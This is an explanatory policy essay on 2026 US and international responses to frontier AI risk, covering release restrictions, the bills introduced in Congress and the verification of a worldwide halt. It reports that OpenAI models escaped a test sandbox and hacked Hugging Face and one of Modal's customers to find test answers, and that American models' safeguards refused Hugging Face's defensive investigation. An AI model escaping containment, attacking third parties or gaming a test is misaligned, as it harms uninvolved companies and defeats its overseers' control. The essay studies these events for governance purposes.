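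Customers have few alternatives, however. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so most countries can't build an equivalent of Fable 5. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He added that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to worry the administration.

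Moving to open-weight models could increase or reduce the risk from each user. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and its developer can't withdraw copies that people have downloaded. But it was less capable than the best closed models. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models succeeded on about 20 with their safeguards turned off.

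### Work inside Anthropic

The order stopped customers from using the models but didn't require Anthropic to stop developing them. Anthropic's American employees could still use Mythos 5 and train its successors, so the order shifted activity from public release to internal use within the same company.

The order may have slowed that work a little, since Anthropic's foreign employees could not legally use the models for two weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser say up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories were born abroad, though many of them must be citizens or permanent residents, who could carry on as before. Anthropic released two more models, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. The company says Claude writes more than 80% of its code, so a powerful model can speed up development even if no customer uses it.

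Customers and most independent researchers could no longer examine Fable 5, while government officials met Anthropic's technical staff almost every day and tested its safeguards. The models became less accountable to the public but more accountable to the Commerce Department, which didn't publish its reasons.

### Permission to release a model

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order specifically ruled out compulsory licensing. Export controls gave the Commerce Department much the same power without a licensing law.

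OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as "government-approved". OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step, and the limits ended within about two weeks. According to Bailey, the government had not officially explained the restrictions on either company by mid-July.

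Tech Policy Press calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Companies have to guess what will satisfy officials, and outsiders can't tell whether a delay is due to a serious danger, a minor flaw or a political dispute. China's system is compulsory but easier to predict. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that developers there must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and that they had registered more than 700 by the end of 2025. Anthropic wants the United States to have a compulsory system too, with the government able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process based on technical evidence.

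An unpredictable system also gives companies a reason to keep their best models to themselves. They have less to fear from release controls if they use a model only for their own research than if they release it and risk an embarrassing recall. There is no good evidence yet that any company has held back a model for this reason.

Embedded evaluators can make such models less secret. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can remove some confidential details. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations work within an agreed scope and can publish their findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

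These evaluators could tell the public about dangerous behaviour in a model that nobody outside the company can use, or about weak controls on its internal use. They can't order the company to stop, and the arrangements are voluntary. If a government made release much harder, evaluators might be the only independent people who still had access to the most powerful models.

### Krueger's case for a moratorium

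Most critics saw the order as a warning against sudden restrictions. In *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, however, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) took it as an encouraging sign that the world could halt AI development.

With one letter and no new law, the United States got Anthropic, a leading AI company, to withdraw its best models worldwide within hours. Anthropic complied even though it thought the decision was wrong, which is evidence against the claim that AI companies are already too powerful for governments to control.

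But turning off a model that runs on a company's own servers is much easier than stopping research. The letter had no effect on Z.ai, and it couldn't have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Anthropic also lost relatively little by obeying, because it could keep selling its other models and working on new ones while it negotiated. A moratorium on development would stop much of that work, giving companies a much stronger reason to fight it in court or continue in secret.

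## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what lawmakers did next

The US government acted on a fear in June 2026, and a month later it had a real accident to respond to. OpenAI was testing how good its models were at cyberattacks and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, describe it as the first publicly confirmed case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems on their own from start to finish.

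The known damage was small. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the AI tools it hosts. The models also compromised a customer of another company, Modal. But the accident was sudden, visible and easy to explain, so it had most of the features of a focusing event. If AI accidents tend to produce panicked bans, the months that followed should show some sign of that.

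### Two bills in two days

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the models were its own. On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to shut down a model that had gone out of control. The FRONTIER Act would make the developers of the most powerful models undergo outside audits.

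Both bills were older than the news, although their timing looks hasty. The draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's announcement. The core of the FRONTIER Act came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that was already public in early June, when Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The research group LawAI had already argued, after the June order against Anthropic, that the country needed a proper legal framework of this kind.

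Senator Mark Warner's proposal also predated OpenAI's disclosure. He had called for companies to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release. Afterwards he said the incident was "precisely why" such testing was necessary, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The White House said only that President Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation.

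The accident mostly gave politicians a reason to bring out proposals they already had. Some people asked for a ban, including Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, who renewed a call for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence. Neither House bill proposed anything close to that.

### What the July bills would restrict

The table compares the two bills as introduced. Compute thresholds are based on either the total number of calculations used in training or the cost of renting the computing power to do them.

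| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act (July version) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Keep the ability to slow or shut down models, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish safety plans and reports, hire auditors, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Emergency power | Homeland Security can order a shutdown after a serious incident | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use if a catastrophe is imminent |
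| Who must comply | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from models that took over $100 million of compute | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for bigger companies |
| Unreleased models | Probably, if the company also sells access to large models | Yes |
| Military work | No specific exemption, but a government laboratory that sells nothing would fall outside | Leaves out risks from lawful federal activity |
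| Foreign developers | Yes on paper, if they meet the same thresholds | Yes on paper, if they do business in or with the United States |

Neither bill would ban frontier development in general. A company could keep training larger models as long as it met the conditions, and an emergency order would apply to a particular company's models.

The Kill Switch Act is poorly suited to the accident that made it famous. Its definition of a serious incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were in the middle of a structured test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the models left their controlled environment. Even then, a shutdown order would have come too late. Covino and colleagues report that the models got out around 9 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI found no evidence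 of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) fits this case better, because it treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident and requires the developer to report whether it was using the model internally. Its 72-hour deadline wouldn't have changed much, though. That period begins when the developer has good reason to think an incident has happened, and OpenAI went public two or three days after finding the evidence. The auditors might have made more difference, since they would have been reviewing OpenAI's internal use of its models before the escape.

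The bill's drafters seem to have considered that development could move elsewhere, at least within the industry. An emergency order would also bind a company's affiliates, so a developer couldn't escape it by moving the project to a sister company. The order would cover the company's successors and anyone who knowingly helped it to continue, and it would normally apply to modified copies of the same model.

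An emergency order requires a finding of "catastrophic risk," and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that this term excludes lawful federal activity. The Commerce Department could therefore halt a company's civilian model while a government laboratory continued similar work. The definition leaves unclear whether a contractor building a model for the armed forces would count as federal activity. Developers could delay publishing a report on a model supplied in confidence for national security, but would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department.

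Bostrom worries about this kind of national-security exemption. It would push little work into the armed forces while civilian development remained legal, but it could have a large effect if the government used its emergency power often.

### Few answers for Congress

Congress was slower to investigate than to introduce bills. Warner spoke to OpenAI employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on Capitol Hill on 29 July. The next day Branch, who works for the consumer-rights group Public Citizen, complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that the accident still hadn't prompted significant oversight by Congress. On 31 July the group joined dozens of other organisations in an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (Public Citizen, 2026).

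Covino and colleagues wanted to know how often internal models at any AI company had exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed. No federal rule required companies to report on internal models. California, New York and Illinois had laws on reporting AI incidents, but Covino and colleagues thought the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident probably fell below the laws' reporting thresholds. The public therefore relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face to disclose information voluntarily.

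More accidents followed. On 6 August, Lieu told CNBC that AI models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies and that Congress had to pass the Kill Switch Act that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). By mid-September, a coalition had written to Senate leaders about a summer-long "wave" of incidents involving several AI agents at once. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also said that lawmakers still had no meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do.

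### AI companies ask for brakes

On 28 July, AI company staff published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In this kind of development, AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

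The statement didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later but didn't want a pause now. This is very close to what Carlsmith means by "building the brakes".

The statement also led to a modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems. Rep. George Whitesides's office describes the bill as a direct response to the statement.

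In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and others went further and made new commitments. By 14 September the Atlantic Council was assessing them in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The proposal to slow down was therefore coming from the developers, while most politicians were asking for tests and audits. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He liked the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let some in voluntarily.

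The coalition behind the ARI letter argued that voluntary promises reach only as far as the companies allow, and it asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. On the same day, 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced a similar appeal to House leaders in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none of them had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

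### The argument over state laws

One reason for the delay was a dispute over whether to override state AI laws, which had little to do with banning AI. The June draft would have overridden those laws for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower but would still have stopped states from imposing new rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Some safety groups that wanted federal regulation opposed this. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the June draft was too weak to justify taking power away from the states.

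By October, politicians in both parties were proposing further measures. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for much of this legislation, supported a kill switch. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that a possible Senate deal between the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was still a long way off. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and the start of the new Congress.

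### Stricter bills in December

That hadn't happened by early December. Instead, Democrats and one Republican put forward stronger bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three main ones:

- **FRONTIER Act (revised):** Trahan's new version relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, hasn't formally joined it.
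- **MONITOR Act:** Schiff's bill would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It also relies on independent organisations for the checks.
- **SAFE AI Act (discussion draft):** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

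All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to limiting development itself. It would let CAISI limit the growth of models' abilities or the resources companies put into development. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would prohibit only one way of doing that research.

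The sponsors themselves link their proposal to the accidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says more mildly that developers should show they've "done their homework" before their models are widely used.

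The SAFE AI draft clearly covers unreleased models, because its tests come before internal use. The MONITOR Act's approval rule applies at release, which gives companies some reason to keep models in-house. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss how the three bills would treat military work or foreign developers, though the clauses on these may matter most for whether development shifts to less accountable actors.

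### What had become law

By early December, Congress had passed none of these bills. Any still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

The states had done more. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. These laws probably didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack.

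The White House has also acted without Congress. In October it set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so companies may have auditors before Congress requires them. But a later administration could drop an executive policy much more easily than it could repeal a law.

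### Careless company or dangerous models?

People who wanted Congress to act disagreed about what had gone wrong. Klonick (2026), a law professor, argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI switched off safeguards, built a poor test environment and exposed another company to harm, then told a story about a machine too clever to contain. She thinks such hype leads lawmakers to the wrong remedy, a kill switch for an overpowerful machine, when the accident showed a need for incident reports, independent audits, liability for harm and security standards for internal tests. She also warns that bad rules are hard to remove once companies have adapted to them, citing cookie notices on websites as an example.

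Klonick's criticism of the Kill Switch Act is convincing because the bill fits the accident so badly. But she doesn't mention the FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced on the same day and which already included the reports and audits she wanted. The SAFE AI draft later added liability. Even if hype was influencing Congress, these proposals were fairly close to what she wanted.

The two explanations, a careless company and dangerous models, also partly overlap. A better test environment might have contained these models, but they chose a target and attacked it without anyone telling them to. Covino and colleagues mention media reports that someone had warned OpenAI its training methods could lead to this kind of incident. If so, the models' behaviour was partly a result of the company's decisions.

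Public Citizen also blames those decisions, but draws a broader conclusion. Branch calls the accident a foreseeable failure of private decision-making and wants mandatory testing before release, standard incident reports, independent checks and a clear government power to intervene. Public Citizen's open letter adds that Congress should act before a worse disaster forces it to. CNAS also argues for preparing early, although its main worry is the future of the AI industry.

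The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a different objection, that a pause would protect the dominant firms. This is plausible for a true pause. If nobody can train a larger model, the companies that already have the best ones keep their lead. Even limits on growth could have this effect, because a newcomer that isn't allowed to improve faster than the leader will never catch up.

This objection is weaker against the bills in Congress. The July FRONTIER Act puts its heaviest duties on developers that have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a start-up would have far less to do. But licensing could still favour big companies if the approval process is slow or expensive, since they can afford to wait.

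Another concern, which Nolan reports is widespread, was that a pause would give China an advantage. Nolan also explains that a company that slowed down alone could fall behind less cautious rivals at home. "Pacing the Frontier" tries to address this by calling for an international effort. The bills would require some time and money from American developers, but audits and incident reports would not stop them from building the next model. The growth limits in the SAFE AI draft could burden them much more if China had no equivalent.

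### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to work out what the attackers had done, which meant giving a model large amounts of real attack data. It first tried American models that run on their developers' servers, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers.

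In this case, a restriction clearly led a legitimate user, Hugging Face, to switch to a foreign model. This is much better evidence than the June traffic figures because Hugging Face explained why it switched. The restriction had no effect on the attacker, since OpenAI had reduced its own models' safeguards for the test.

But the safeguards came from American companies, not a government order, and only the use of AI moved, since Z.ai had already built GLM-5.2. The switch probably also lowered the risk, because Hugging Face was investigating a crime. The result would have been worse if an attacker had made the same switch after the same refusals.

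Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, took the incident as proof that every defender needs broad access to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. That view fits his company's business, which is sharing open models. Covino and colleagues suggest a narrower approach that would give federal agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to models with strong cyber abilities. Hugging Face might not have qualified. OpenAI offered it special access after the attack, but defenders need such arrangements before an attack.

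### A delayed response

There is little sign of overreaction so far. Congress passed no bans in the four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. The clearest halt came from OpenAI, which deactivated the unreleased model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it. It also tightened controls on its testing and said some of them would slow its research. The harshest federal action of the year, the June order against Anthropic, came before the accident.

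The proposals also got tougher over time, whereas panic should have produced the toughest ones first. In July the leading bills were about audits and shutdown orders, and one of them would have weakened state regulation. By December they included licences, government inspectors and limits on the growth of AI abilities. The Hugging Face accident wasn't solely responsible for this change, because further incidents, whistleblowers, warnings from AI companies and an election came in between.

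The response is therefore better described as delayed than excessive, and the delay isn't unusual. A test ban came nine years after Castle Bravo. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could stop issuing operating licences immediately because it already existed and had the power to do so. AI had no such regulator, so Congress would have to create one.

The government has underreacted on incident reporting, though. A requirement to tell officials when an internal model escapes imposes little burden, leaves development legal and has support from people who disagree about most other things. Congress still hadn't enacted one by December.

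An accident that did little damage is also weak evidence of what a government would do after one that killed hundreds of people. Officials might then use whatever emergency powers they had, and the July bills would give them quite different powers. The Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for a shutdown order, and the order stays in force while a company appeals to Homeland Security. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and officials could renew a final order only with a new written finding that the danger was still imminent.

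## A worldwide halt to frontier AI: could development continue out of sight?

A US emergency order would have little force over a laboratory in Beijing, so many people who want to halt frontier AI call for an international agreement. But a government or company might still continue development in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after it signed the treaty banning them.

### What a treaty would prohibit

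Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks building superintelligence any time soon would probably cause human extinction.

Their treaty limits the total number of calculations used to train a model:

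| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with advance approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Less than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited above 10²³ operations |

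The top limit, 10²⁴ operations, is very low. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than that by mid-2025, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would start to apply at 100 times that amount. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to keep it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. The treaty would also restrict research into more capable general-purpose models, more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Research on narrower uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

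The United States and China would do most of the checking. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site for each monitored training run and approve it in writing. If a member suspected a secret project, an executive council could demand access to the site within 24 hours. But the council would start with only these two countries as members and decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could veto action over biological weapons at the UN Security Council. Each country would still have its own intelligence agencies and its inspectors at the other's declared sites.

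*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses other proposals that use a compute limit. Under one, by Miotti and Wasil, member countries would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The campaign group PauseAI would also consider a model's size.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, suggest that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI work worldwide, and decide later whether to use it. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes.

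### How a halt would end

The MIRI treaty has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and experts agree that their methods work. That could take decades. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other members could still attack its AI facilities if it then tried to build superintelligence.

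In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None listed conditions that would end the whole treaty. For AI, Finke recommends a halt of fixed length, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely resume. Governments could then raise the compute limit in steps.

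Finke would also let countries leave with only four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre so far took to build. Members could then respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Making it easy to leave makes a treaty more attractive to sign but also easier to abandon, while a government that feels trapped in a treaty may cheat instead of leaving.

### One country or all of them

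Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

Most of that catching up wouldn't be displacement, since the Chinese company would have done the work anyway. But if only one country halts development, researchers and investors can legally move to another. Under a worldwide halt, they could continue only in a country outside the treaty or by breaking the law.

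Barnett and Scher still see an American halt as a somewhat useful first step. One government could arrange it faster than a treaty, and its willingness to make the sacrifice would show other countries that it took the danger seriously. It could then use its lead to negotiate. With a lead of six or seven months, though, negotiators would have to work much faster than those who took nine years after the Castle Bravo nuclear test to agree on a partial test ban.

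### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most AI chips need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory these processors use.

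Inspectors at these factories could count new chips and track them to their buyers. They would need similar access in China, which has begun to make some notable AI chips.

Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with more than 100,000 H100 chips would be hard to hide because of its size and electricity use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

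Inspectors would have to find the chips and also know what they are doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does, so slower connections could make large-scale training impractical while still letting a data centre serve its customers. Inspectors could also measure power use, install tamper-proof cameras and repeat some of the declared work to check that it matched what the operator said. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras to watch nuclear sites.

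Chips that could securely report their own use would make inspections less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that robust versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or check that the chips were switched off. Large-scale training is therefore easier to detect than biological weapons work, but harder to detect than a large nuclear test, which instruments can pick up from another continent.

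### What would make a halt harder to check

Barnett, who is also at MIRI, worries about chips spreading to more owners and more countries. Smuggled chips leave no reliable sales records, and a government that expected a halt might stockpile chips beforehand. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. But if the world had enough chips in total, inspectors could find 95% of them and the remaining 5% could still be enough for a dangerous project. Barnett proposes that small customers rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying their own chips.

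Developers are also learning to split one training run between several sites (distributed training). If this became efficient enough, a project would not need a single huge data centre, which is the easiest kind to find. Governments could monitor smaller clusters too, but would then have to inspect many more businesses and universities.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest estimate, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to shrink to one chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Ordinary home computers might eventually be powerful enough to matter.

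For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research is much harder to check than training, but today's researchers rely heavily on large experiments, which makes checking easier.

A finished model is even harder to control. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The biggest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. No government can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy. If a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which Barnett thinks could be prohibitively difficult. A ban passed after a disaster could easily face this problem, because the model that caused the disaster would already exist.

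### How long a hidden project would need

Suppose that all legal frontier training stops and a hidden project has 1% of the compute that went into the best model at the time of the halt. If that model took 10,000 to 100,000 chips, 1% would equal 100 to 1,000 chips running for the same length of time. Scher and colleagues are unsure that anyone would find roughly that many chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the hidden project would have about as much compute as the largest runs used a little under three years before the halt.

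To match the best model, the project would have to use its compute 100 times more efficiently, which takes about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100). If efficiency doubles every *T* months, the project catches up after 6.6 × *T* months.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of efficiency growth. The result is about 2.5-fold a year, which makes *T* about nine months:

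6.6 × 9 months ≈ 60 months, or 5 years

Other estimates vary widely. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold a year. The table also shows the case where the hidden project has 10% of the compute instead of 1%.

| Source of estimate | Efficiency gain per year | *T* | Catch-up time with 1% | Catch-up time with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, slow end | 1.5× | 20 months | 11 years | 5.5 years |
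| Tadepalli, central | 2.5× | 9 months | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 7.6 months | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| *From AGI to ASI* | 6× | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| Tadepalli, fast end | 7.5× | 4.1 months | 2.3 years | 1.1 years |
| Barnett, highest | 60× | 2 months | 1.1 years | 7 months |

Carlsmith's figure of about four and a half years, which used an older estimate of *T*, is close to the middle of the table. None of these estimates fits the problem exactly. For example, Tadepalli's main source measures how cheaply people can run a model that reaches a given score on a science test, but the hidden project needs to train one cheaply.

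The calculation assumes that the project starts with the best algorithms and gets every later improvement. That might be true of a leading developer that continued in secret with its government's help. A newcomer would have to steal those methods or work them out for itself.

It also assumes that efficiency keeps improving at its pre-halt rate, which is unlikely if most researchers stop. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient with each doubling of cumulative research, so a hundredfold gain requires that total to grow about 74-fold. The field could achieve that growth in five years only because leading laboratories have been more than doubling their staff every year.

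If research continued at its pre-halt level but stopped growing, the same gain would take about 85 years. That estimate may be too long, since large teams often duplicate each other's work. If doubling the research effort speeds up progress by only 40%, the gain would take about 18 years. A small secret team would be slower in either case.

AI could speed the work up again by doing the research itself. Tadepalli simulated AI progress with no extra chips or human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, and a hidden project would have far fewer chips for running AI researchers than the leading laboratories have. Still, the possibility makes the longest estimates less reassuring.

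Algorithmic progress may not be steady. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design that modern language models use. A hidden project might make little progress for years and then find something that saves it several years of work.

So five years is best treated as a rough middle estimate, and only of the time needed to reach the level at which everyone else stopped. That level might already be dangerous if the halt followed a disaster. If the halt came early enough, it wouldn't be very dangerous, and the project would need longer to reach a level that was.

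Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He believes the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research. But MIRI thinks the world may need a halt lasting decades, and Carlsmith considers the difficulty of restricting algorithms a serious and possibly fatal problem for a halt that long.

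### What a military exemption would allow

Much more work could continue under a national-security exemption than in a hidden project. If the armed forces could legally use half the compute that went into the best model, they would need only one doubling of efficiency to match it, which takes nine months at Tadepalli's central rate. If they could use as much compute as the leading developer had, the halt wouldn't slow them down. They could also hire the researchers and companies whose civilian work had become illegal.

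The MIRI treaty does not exempt military work from its limits, but sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues admit that unequal checks could undermine the agreement if members saw them as unfair.

Barnett expects military sites to be one of the hardest parts of verification. A government may refuse to let a rival into its military data centres or classified research programmes even if it isn't breaking the rules, and the rival then has no way of knowing whether it is. The START treaties offer some precedent for overcoming this, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites.

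Military AI work is less open to the public. Independent researchers can't test a secret model, and people it harms may never find out what happened. But military work isn't always less accountable to government. In a democracy, elected politicians control the armed forces' budget and can question the people in charge. Private AI companies have had few safety obligations, and Scher and colleagues fear that one to ten people at such a company could end up controlling superintelligence. How accountable military work is depends a lot on the government involved. The American biological weapons programme had to answer to Congress, while the Soviet one misled its country's leaders.

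Whether military work is less safe is also unclear. Barnett and Scher compare the risks of three possible policies: light regulation of private companies, an American national project to build advanced AI first, and an international halt. (A national project wouldn't necessarily be run by the military, but it would have similar aims.)

| Risk | Light regulation | US national project | International halt |
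|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | High | High | Low |
| Misuse | High | Low | Low |
| War | Medium | High | Low |
| Lasting harm such as a global dictatorship | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, so they are weak evidence for its advantages. The comparison between the first two columns is more informative. Barnett and Scher rate a national project better than light regulation on misuse, because a government could impose safeguards and keep models away from criminals, but worse on war and dictatorship, and no better on loss of control.

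The risk ratio, *k*, could therefore be above or below 1 for military work, depending on which danger is greatest. Secret weapons programmes have had terrible accidents, including the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, but nobody has the data to tell whether they have more than comparable civilian laboratories.

The effect on other countries is a stronger reason to oppose a military exemption. If the United States stopped its companies but exempted its armed forces, China would have to assume that the American military was still building more powerful models, and would have good reason to do the same. An exemption could therefore defeat an international halt even if the military handled its models more carefully than companies did.

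### How advocates would deal with cheating

Scher and colleagues agree that a halt covering only cautious countries would fail because others would continue, so they want to give governments reasons to join. Members could keep their AI chips and use existing models under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage its project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

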